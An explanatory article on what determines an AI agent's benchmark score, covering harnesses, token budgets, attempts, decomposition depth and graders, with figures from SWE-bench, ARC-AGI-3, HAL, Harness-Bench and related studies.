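# Judging an AI agent's claimed benchmark score: what a fair report must disclose

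## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them. Developers run a system on every task, count the successes and publish the percentage. Early benchmarks for large language models (programs that produce text in response to text) consisted mostly of questions, with one answer per prompt. As the models improved, developers began to test them as agents, which work through a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and checking the results before continuing.

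A language model on its own can only output text. To act, it needs software that presents the task, carries out the commands the model writes and decides when to stop. This software is called the harness, or in many papers the scaffold. The model and harness together make up the agent system, and an agent benchmark always tests them as a pair. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes this point in its definitions. It also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate infrastructure that hands out tasks and collects scores.

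### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench is one of the most widely used benchmarks for coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) that a human programmer later resolved. The system under test receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. The human patches changed about 33 lines on average. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a later subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable, became standard in announcements of new models.

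Anthropic published a typical run on one such task by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The harness pasted the issue into a prompt and gave the model two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model first listed the contents of the repository, then wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the bug. It changed the source code, ran the script again to check the change, and submitted its work after 12 steps. At each step, the harness sent the model the text so far, extracted the command from the reply, executed it, and added the output to the text for the next step. The complete record of such a run is called its trajectory.

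Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token count is the usual measure of how much work a run took. Since the harness sends the history back with each step, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* documentation from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers. A twelve-step run is short, since many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful runs took hundreds of steps and more than 100,000 tokens.

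After the system submits its work, a grader decides whether it solved the task. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. In SWE-bench it is a program that applies the submitted patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing features still work. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass. The model never sees these tests, so it can appear to have fixed the bug and still fail. Anthropic found runs that had solved the problem in a way the original tests did not accept.

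An attempt is one run on one task. In the simplest scheme, the agent gets one attempt per task, each attempt scores 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and the benchmark score is the average. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so under this scheme each is worth 0.2 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 49% means it solved about 245 of them.

### The score as a function of its inputs

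Several recent papers write this dependence down. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use B(M, H), the benchmark score of model M under harness H. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, add the grader as a third argument. Someone trying to interpret an announced percentage needs a longer list:

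score = f(M, H, d, b, k, s, u, a, e, g)

| Input | What it covers | An example of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| M, model | Exact version, sampling and reasoning settings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version |
| H, harness | Prompt, tools, memory, retries, stopping rule | One loop with a shell tool and an editing tool |
| d, decomposition depth | Levels at which the system splits a task into subtasks for further model calls or agents | 0: one model works on the whole task |
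| b, token budget | The most tokens the system may use on one task | Epoch AI allows 2 million, plus 20 million cheap re-reads of earlier text |
| k and s, attempts and selection rule | How many tries per task, and how the system picks the one that counts | One patch, or the best of several |
| u, tuning iterations | Rounds of changing the system, measuring its score and deciding what to keep | Anthropic tested its tool descriptions and rewrote them where models stumbled |
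| a, task access | Whether the builders or the system could see tasks or answers | Epoch AI cuts network access and deletes the later project history, which contains the human fix |
| e, machines | Containers, memory, time limits | Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they run unreliably on its machines |
| g, grader | The tests or judge, and their version | The project's own tests, all of which must pass |

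The inputs overlap. Decomposition depth and the rule for choosing among attempts are strictly features of the harness, but they have their own letters because one named harness can run with several settings of each. Tuning happens before the test begins. It shapes the harness and sometimes the model, so a perfect copy of the finished system would already contain its effects. It still matters to a reader, because a team that tries two hundred variants on the same tasks and keeps the best will keep some that were lucky and some that suit only those tasks. The usual protection is to test on held-out tasks, which played no part in building or tuning the system. Task access can affect the score before or during the test, because the model may have seen the answer in training or the agent may find it on the web.

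An agent's score can change with the number of attempts it gets at each task and how those attempts are counted. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of solving any given task and makes three independent attempts at each. The chance that all three succeed, called pass^3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The agent's builders could therefore truthfully report a score of 42%, 75% or 98%, depending on what they count.

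The function f gives an expected value, but model outputs vary from run to run, and a published percentage is the result of one run or the mean of a few.

Existing advice on reporting covers most of these inputs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of harness design, says reports should include at least the model version, harness identity, tool privileges, retry and timeout policy, execution environment, token usage where available, and records from the grader or the run. This list omits tuning and prior access to the tasks, a serious gap because they largely determine whether a score carries over to new work.

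### Why the model's name is not enough

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two different SWE-bench Verified scores for what was nominally the same model from the same provider. The scores, one from a paper and one from a blog post, differed by around ten points, or about 50 of the 500 tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code repository but could not work out which score to cite. One report had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one. The maintainers had also retagged the official loop in the meantime, so even its version was hard to recover. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered both reports' approaches reasonable, but neither report included enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the scores were comparable.

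The harness is the most obvious explanation, and it could account for the whole ten-point gap. In a review of why benchmark results differ, Epoch AI found that switching harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. But an outsider who knows only that the harnesses differed cannot attribute all ten points to them, because budgets, attempts or task lists may also have differed. Developers do not always run all 500 of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

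A name doesn't fully specify M either. Providers of closed models sometimes point an existing name at a newer version without notice, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask that reports state the date of the run. The interface used to call the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI relates that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on the benchmark tau-bench between calling its model through its own interface and through the standard one.

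### Three readings of one number

People read an agent's score as a measure of the model, the whole system, or progress in the field. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that only the whole-system reading is currently well defined. That seems right, though even this reading holds only under certain conditions.

As a measure of the system, the percentage records what one combination of model and harness achieved on these tasks under these limits. A buyer can use it if the product on sale is the system that was tested, with the same budget and number of attempts. Price matters too. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, separates model evaluation, which helps researchers see what improves a model, from downstream evaluation, which helps people choose a system to build on. It recommends that downstream evaluation measure cost in dollars. *New Report*, from the US standards agency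 NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar tasks. A buyer nearly always cares about the wider population, so the benchmark tasks need to be held out and reasonably like the buyer's own.

A score is evidence about the model only if it comes from a comparison that holds everything else fixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs. One runs every model in the same disclosed harness, and the other runs several models in several harnesses and reports how much of the variation comes from each. The single-harness design takes fewer runs, but its ranking holds only for that harness. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that on web tasks Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a test in either alone would have favoured one company. Some object that separating model from harness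 is artificial because nobody uses a model without a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues grant this for deployment, but a claim that one model is better than another still needs evidence about the model itself.

The model must also make the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, a rule that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues drew from an audit of their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In ComtradeBench, an agent fetches trade records page by page from an unreliable mock data service, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. Two leading models from different companies both scored 97.5, and a script containing no language model scored 96.8. The harness had been doing the retrying, paging, cleaning and submitting itself, and the grader checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones. When the researchers gave those decisions to the models and graded against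 the true records, eight models that had looked alike scored between 0.974 and 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the grader alone left every model tied. If the harness makes the decisions being measured, the benchmark's owners can either return them to the model or label the score as a result for the system.

Measuring progress in the field is the most demanding use of a score, because the tasks and test setup have to stay the same for years. In the original SWE-bench paper, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks; Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified. Much of that rise is real, but the two figures measure different things. Claude 2 had no agent harness. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single attempt. It was also tested on the full set of tasks, some of which were impossible to solve from the issue alone. Epoch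 AI had the same problem with its own results in February 2026, when scores rose significantly after it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits. It re-ran key models, and its default chart now shows only results from after the change.

### Disclosure and validity

A benchmark can also become less reliable over time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that models have been exposed to the tasks or their answers, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include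 at least ten percentage points from broken tasks.

Fuller reporting by the companies that quoted SWE-bench Pro scores would not have repaired those tasks, because disclosing how a test was done does not make it valid. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found low disclosure across the agent papers they audited, but they stress that their marks measure disclosure, not quality. A paper may get a poor mark because it leaves out the details of careful work, and a perfect mark does not rule out a contaminated test.

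*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which maps recommendations from the literature on evaluation, found that it discusses reporting and transparency most, and how to run evaluations much less. Part of the reason may be that an outsider can check a report for missing details in an hour, whereas checking validity requires examining the tasks and the grader. For SWE-bench, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated extra tests for patches that had already passed. On average, 29.6% of these patches behaved differently from the human fix. Different behaviour is not always wrong, so this is not a direct count of errors, but it is too large to ignore when comparing two systems whose scores differ by three points.

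Disclosure is useful partly because it lets researchers test the grader. The ComtradeBench grader is a public program, so Zhang, Motaali and colleagues could run it on a set of invented records with tidy documentation. The invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

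## The harness around the model

Every harness runs a loop of three procedures, which *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) calls C, U and T. At step t, the state s(t) holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. C builds a context C(s(t)) from the state, the model reads it and chooses an action, and U executes the action and produces s(t+1). The loop repeats until T signals a stop. The model reads only the context, so it can't use any part of the state that C leaves out.

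Released harnesses differ in all three procedures at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a score. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building MH-Lab, a small harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. They used it to run two open-weight models (models anyone can download) on 107 medical tasks: clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, data workflows, and browser tasks such as resolving an insurance denial.

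### What each decision changes

When a long run produces more text than the model can read at once, MH-Lab has the model summarise the older history. With summaries off, 67 of 72 browser runs by Qwen3.6-35B exceeded this limit, and its average browser score fell from 0.44 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score hardly changed on the much shorter calculation tasks.

Shortening the history can also lose information. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared seven harnesses, most of them with ten models, on 300 office and software tasks. They inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness. In 38 of these, the harness replaced a tool's output with a notice about compaction (the shortening of old text) before the model had seen that output.

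Tool calls can fail when the tools' names or calling rules are unfamiliar to the model. In one MH-Lab variant, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a generic wrapper. The models found the tools but called them directly by name, so the harness rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 calculation runs. Qwen still reached the same score but used three times as many tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B lost points on all four kinds of task.

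A similar problem explains at least part of the largest gap on Harness-Bench's 274 general tasks, which involve no images or other media. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, but Qwen kept calling one, while other models opened the files through the command line. Yao and colleagues found such calls on only 33 of the 261 tasks they inspected, so the missing tool can't explain the whole gap. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out the key decisions but never wrote the output files.

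Some harnesses show the model a written plan at every step. When Wang and colleagues removed it, GPT-OSS-120B quit browser tasks much sooner. Its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63 and its score fell from 0.18 to roughly zero, while Qwen's browser score didn't change.

A harness's rules for handling errors and stopping determine whether a run produces anything to grade. Even among the 1,400 full-credit runs that Yao and colleagues analysed, 403 contained at least one error. A harness can help by checking the work before accepting it. In ZeroClaw, one of the five released harnesses in the medical study, such a check raised Qwen's score on patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51. But Qwen hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in ZeroClaw, while it usually finished with an answer in Codex and Claude Code, the coding harnesses of OpenAI and Anthropic.

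On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability on these tasks therefore comes from how often the system gives an answer.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

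| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

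The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own context-management features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

The headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, is between the Standard harness at maximum effort and the Provider Adapter at high effort. At matched effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to 80 at low. The Provider Adapter also costs less at every effort level. Even with no reasoning effort it reaches 96.7%, 34 points above the best Standard result. Effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but only 3 in the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each score comes from a single run, so those 3 points could easily be noise. The Provider Adapter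 results suggest that Astra's performance on these games depends mostly on memory, whereas the Standard results alone would suggest that it depends on heavy reasoning.

OpenAI had traced the cause in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning the model wrote before each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

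OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. The token savings make sense, because a model that retains the rules of a game doesn't have to rediscover them. ARC Prize also found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort.

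Both organisations switched on the two changes together, so the published scores don't separate their effects. If Astra writes no private reasoning at the "none" effort setting, there is nothing to preserve, so compaction or some other feature of the adapter must account for the 61-point gap in the table's bottom row. It is unclear why Astra scored higher in the Standard harness at "none" than at low effort.

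### Gaps on other benchmarks

Astra gained more from a change of harness than most models do, but double-digit gaps are common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. It mostly used harnesses that earlier researchers had written for the specific benchmark. On some benchmarks it also ran a generalist harness, which keeps the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark. The specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers.

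Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote some of the score gaps HAL found between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, the specialised harness, and 34% in the generalist one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12% in the same two harnesses. For o4-mini the gap was nearly 48 points.

The generalist harness lowered the scores of both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 by 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points with either harness. When a harness lowers every model's score equally, scores from reports that used different harnesses can't be fairly compared, but the ranking within each harness stays the same. Rankings change only when a harness helps some models more than others.

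Small samples exaggerate the score gaps between harnesses. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses that come with tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that one model's score differed by up to 27 points between harnesses. They ran only 15 tasks per combination, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. When they repeated one combination without changing anything, its score moved by two tasks.

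### Model, harness and interaction

When researchers run every model in every harness, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose, each score B(M, H) breaks down into four parts:

B(M, H) = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the distance between a model's average across all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the same thing for a harness's average across all models. The interaction is what remains, the extent to which this particular pair does better or worse than its two averages predict. In such a complete grid the variances add up:

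Var(B) = Var(model effects) + Var(harness effects) + Var(interactions)

For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in HAL's two harnesses, the interaction between model and harness is zero. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among frontier models of comparable ability, the harness and its interaction with the model together affect scores more than the model does. If they are right, many gains that developers credit to a better model came from a better harness.

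They tested this with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness kept the whole history, never retried a failed tool call and accepted empty patches. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved relevant ones, simplified the tool descriptions and retried up to three times. The full harness added a self-check at every step, detection of repeated loops, and a way to return to an earlier checkpoint. The average scores, in percent, were:

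| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5. Judging from the logs, this seems to be because models in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke another feature, whereas the full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before submission.

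The paper's headline figure is 7.8, the ratio of the average variance across harnesses for a fixed model (18.48 squared percentage points) to the average variance across models for a fixed harness (2.37). Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Separating out the interaction splits the variance in the nine scores into 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction, so the harness alone accounts for about 88% of the variance.

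Much of this striking result comes from the study's design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these models because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and models chosen this way will show little variance between them. They also deliberately chose very different harnesses, including a minimal one so bare that few developers would publish a score from it. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3.

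The paper also counts six reversals in the ranking of two models, out of nine possible comparisons. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. So the experiment supports a narrow version of the thesis, that among near-equal models on these coding tasks, going from a poor harness to a good one matters more than the choice of model. It doesn't show that harnesses usually matter more than models.

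Studies with more varied models and ready-made harnesses find the reverse, that the model matters more than the harness. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five released harnesses, three times each, for 8,025 runs. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

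In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in its maker's harness and in a shared one called Terminus-2. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. Their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Such a wide range makes the model look more important, about as much as comparing nearly tied models makes the harness look more important.

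*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 repaired coding tasks. Changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, though both were already above 95%, which left little room for difference. Inkling, the weakest of the three, moved by 7.5 points. Yao and colleagues also found that the higher-scoring of their ten models varied less between harnesses.

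A variance share depends on how much the models in the sample differ, and how much the harnesses do. When a frontier model is compared with a much smaller one, the difference between the models will usually decide the result. But companies tend to advertise leads of a few points over a close rival. In Harness-Bench, the scores of nine of the ten models changed by 5 to 9.5 points on the general tasks when only the harness changed, which is enough to create or erase such a lead.

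Running more tasks doesn't solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed HAL's data to estimate how far its rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × harness) / number of harnesses)

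where V(model) is the variance between models and V(model × harness) is the variance of the interaction. The number of tasks has dropped out, and only testing in more harnesses shrinks the remaining error. For rankings of complete systems, a model plus a particular harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For rankings of the models themselves it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and infinitely many tasks would have added at most 0.10. HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark, so these estimates are rough, but the difference between the two kinds of ranking is large.

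### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness a published score should use. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness because it gives every provider the same minimal interface, so scores can be compared directly. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends comparing models with evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, because it trains and deploys its models that way. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra confirmed that the effect is large, and buyers of the product will get the version that retains reasoning.

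The case for a common harness is strongest when someone wants to rank models. The HAL team surveyed earlier work on its nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of HAL's models in the same harness. Changing the harness can move a score by more than the gap between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that six leading models spanned 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, by moving from SEAL to Claude Code. A company that compares its own model's score in its own harness with a rival's score in the common one could gain about twice the spread between those six models.

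A harness that treats all models identically can still favour some of them, as HAL's web tasks showed for Claude and OpenAI models. Discarding private reasoning, for example, presumably does the most harm to the models that rely on it most. To estimate how much a shared harness lowers performance, Yao and colleagues used one set of tasks to pick the best harness for each model and the single best harness for all models, then compared the two choices on held-out tasks. Matching harnesses to individual models raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points and barely changed the average score. In that sample, a well-chosen shared harness lowered performance only modestly, though Astra shows that a badly matched one can lower it severely.

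A provider's own harness isn't always the best one for its models. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, all three OpenAI models scored about two points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex, though Codex was ahead on the 26 tasks with images and other media. In the medical study, a harness had a clear lead over the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type, and both times it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. A score from the provider's harness therefore represents the product fairly, but it may not show the most the model can do.

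The sensible answer is to publish both, as ARC Prize now does, with a label on each.

### What to disclose about the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a seven-part "harness card" for every submission. The details that matter most in the evidence above are these:

- The harness's name and exact version, with its code or configuration if possible, and any changes made for this benchmark.
- The prompts and tools, including limits on the tools. One of the harnesses that Dan and colleagues tested kills any command after 30 seconds by default, which a reader would never guess from its name.
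- How much text the model can read at once, what happens to older text after that, and whether private reasoning survives between requests. For Astra at high effort, the answers separate 54.8% from 99.9%.
- The rules for retries, for checks before submission and for stopping, how the grader treats unfinished runs, and how many runs ended without an answer.
- The reasoning effort behind every score in a comparison.

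A claim that one model beats another needs to be tested in a second harness. The smallest useful test runs both models in both harnesses, on the same tasks and under the same limits. If the same model wins in both, the lead probably isn't an artefact of the harness. If the order flips, the company can still say its system won, but it should name the harness next to the model.

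## Decomposition depth and the number of agents

A harness can run the whole task with one model in one loop, or split it among multiple model calls or agents. Adding even one subagent can change a ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that a search subagent called WarpGrep raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

In a typical system of this kind, a planner divides the task into subtasks. The harness passes each subtask to a worker, which may be a single model call or a full agent with its own tools. Another model call or a test program may check each result and send bad ones back. A final call combines the results into one answer. When one agent does the planning, checking and combining, developers usually call it the orchestrator.

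Each worker has its own context, with its subtask and anything the parent passed along. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this as a stack. The model reads only the top layer, and when it has solved a subproblem, only the answer goes back to the layer below. This keeps the parent's context short, which helps on long tasks. But if a worker leaves an important detail out of its answer, the parent never receives it.

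### Depth, breadth and length

Decomposition depth is the number of levels at which a task is split into subtasks. At depth 1 the workers solve their subtasks themselves, and at depth 2 they can hand parts to workers of their own. The maximum depth is the limit the builders set, and the realised depth is the depth a particular run reaches. Because the model often decides whether to split a task, a system with a maximum depth of 3 may never get past depth 1 on an easy one.

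Breadth is the number of subtasks at one level, and length is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Ten workers searching ten websites at once have a breadth of 10 but finish in about the time one worker takes to search one website. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, apply this distinction when counting calls for several designs. An orchestrator that runs r rounds with n workers, each taking up to k turns, makes on the order of r × n × k calls, but the workers within a round run side by side. A report that mentions only "100 agents" could mean a hundred parallel searches, where one bad search may do little harm, or a chain of a hundred steps, which one bad step can ruin.

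### The arithmetic of a tree

Suppose every call above the lowest level splits its task into b parts, down to depth d. (Here b is the branching factor, not the token budget.) The number of calls is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

With a branching factor of b = 3 and a depth of d = 4, the task takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 calls. At 20,000 tokens per call, it uses 2.42 million tokens. Increasing the depth to 5 would bring it to 364 calls and 7.28 million tokens.

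Suppose that each call is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the final answer is right only if every call is. The whole tree then succeeds with probability 0.99^121, or 29.6%. If the system instead makes every call three times and takes the majority answer, each majority is right with probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 99.97%, and the whole tree succeeds 96.5% of the time. This takes three times the tokens, 7.26 million, about as many as going to the fifth level would have used.

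Real systems break these assumptions, especially independence, because the three votes usually come from one model reading the same prompt. Suppose that on one call in a thousand the model is wrong every time, and that it errs at random on the others just often enough to keep its average accuracy at 99%. Voting can't fix the repeated errors, so the tree's success rate falls from 96.5% to 86%. Voting also requires a program to compare the answers, which is easy for numbers and hard for plans or patches.

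Requiring every call to be right can be too strict, because a parent may detect a bad result and some subtasks barely affect the answer. The calls also differ in importance, since a bad split at the top can spoil everything beneath it.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

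The researchers' system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER completed the puzzle without error.

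The mathematics explains why such a small lead was enough. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that the whole run succeeds. With p = 99.9%, that chance is practically zero for a lead of one vote, 35% for a lead of two, and 99.9% for a lead of three. A lead of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The method also depends on very small subtasks. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

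Errors were nearly, but not completely, independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two runs of the model never failed on the same move. In the full run, though, more moves than expected started with two wrong votes, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers made these double failures rarer.

MAKER shows that voting on tiny steps can make a cheap model reliable over a very long chain. It doesn't show that a model can find such steps itself, because the researchers deliberately supplied the strategy and defined what a step was, to separate execution from planning. Most tasks that companies care about, such as fixing a bug, don't come with a known strategy. MAKER's million "agents" are also calls to one model with one prompt template, so a count of agents means little unless the report defines what an agent is.

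### What recursion adds

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to split a long input. Their system, an RLM, stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the input's length. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. At depth 0 it can run code but can't make such calls. At depth 1 it can call a plain model. At greater depths it can pass pieces to further RLMs until it reaches the maximum depth, where a recursive call becomes a call to a plain model.

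They tested GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls, and Qwen3-Coder. OOLONG tasks require the model to label and count nearly every line of a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition. CodeQA has questions about a codebase, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered over 1,000 documents. The scores were:

| Model and benchmark | Plain model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
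|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
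| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

The depth-0 column is the most informative because it shows how much of the gain comes without recursion. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 gains 58 points between the plain model and depth 1, but 44 of them come from keeping the text in a variable and working on it with code, which the system already does at depth 0. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same change accounts for 88 of 91 points, since the documents are far too long for the plain model to read.

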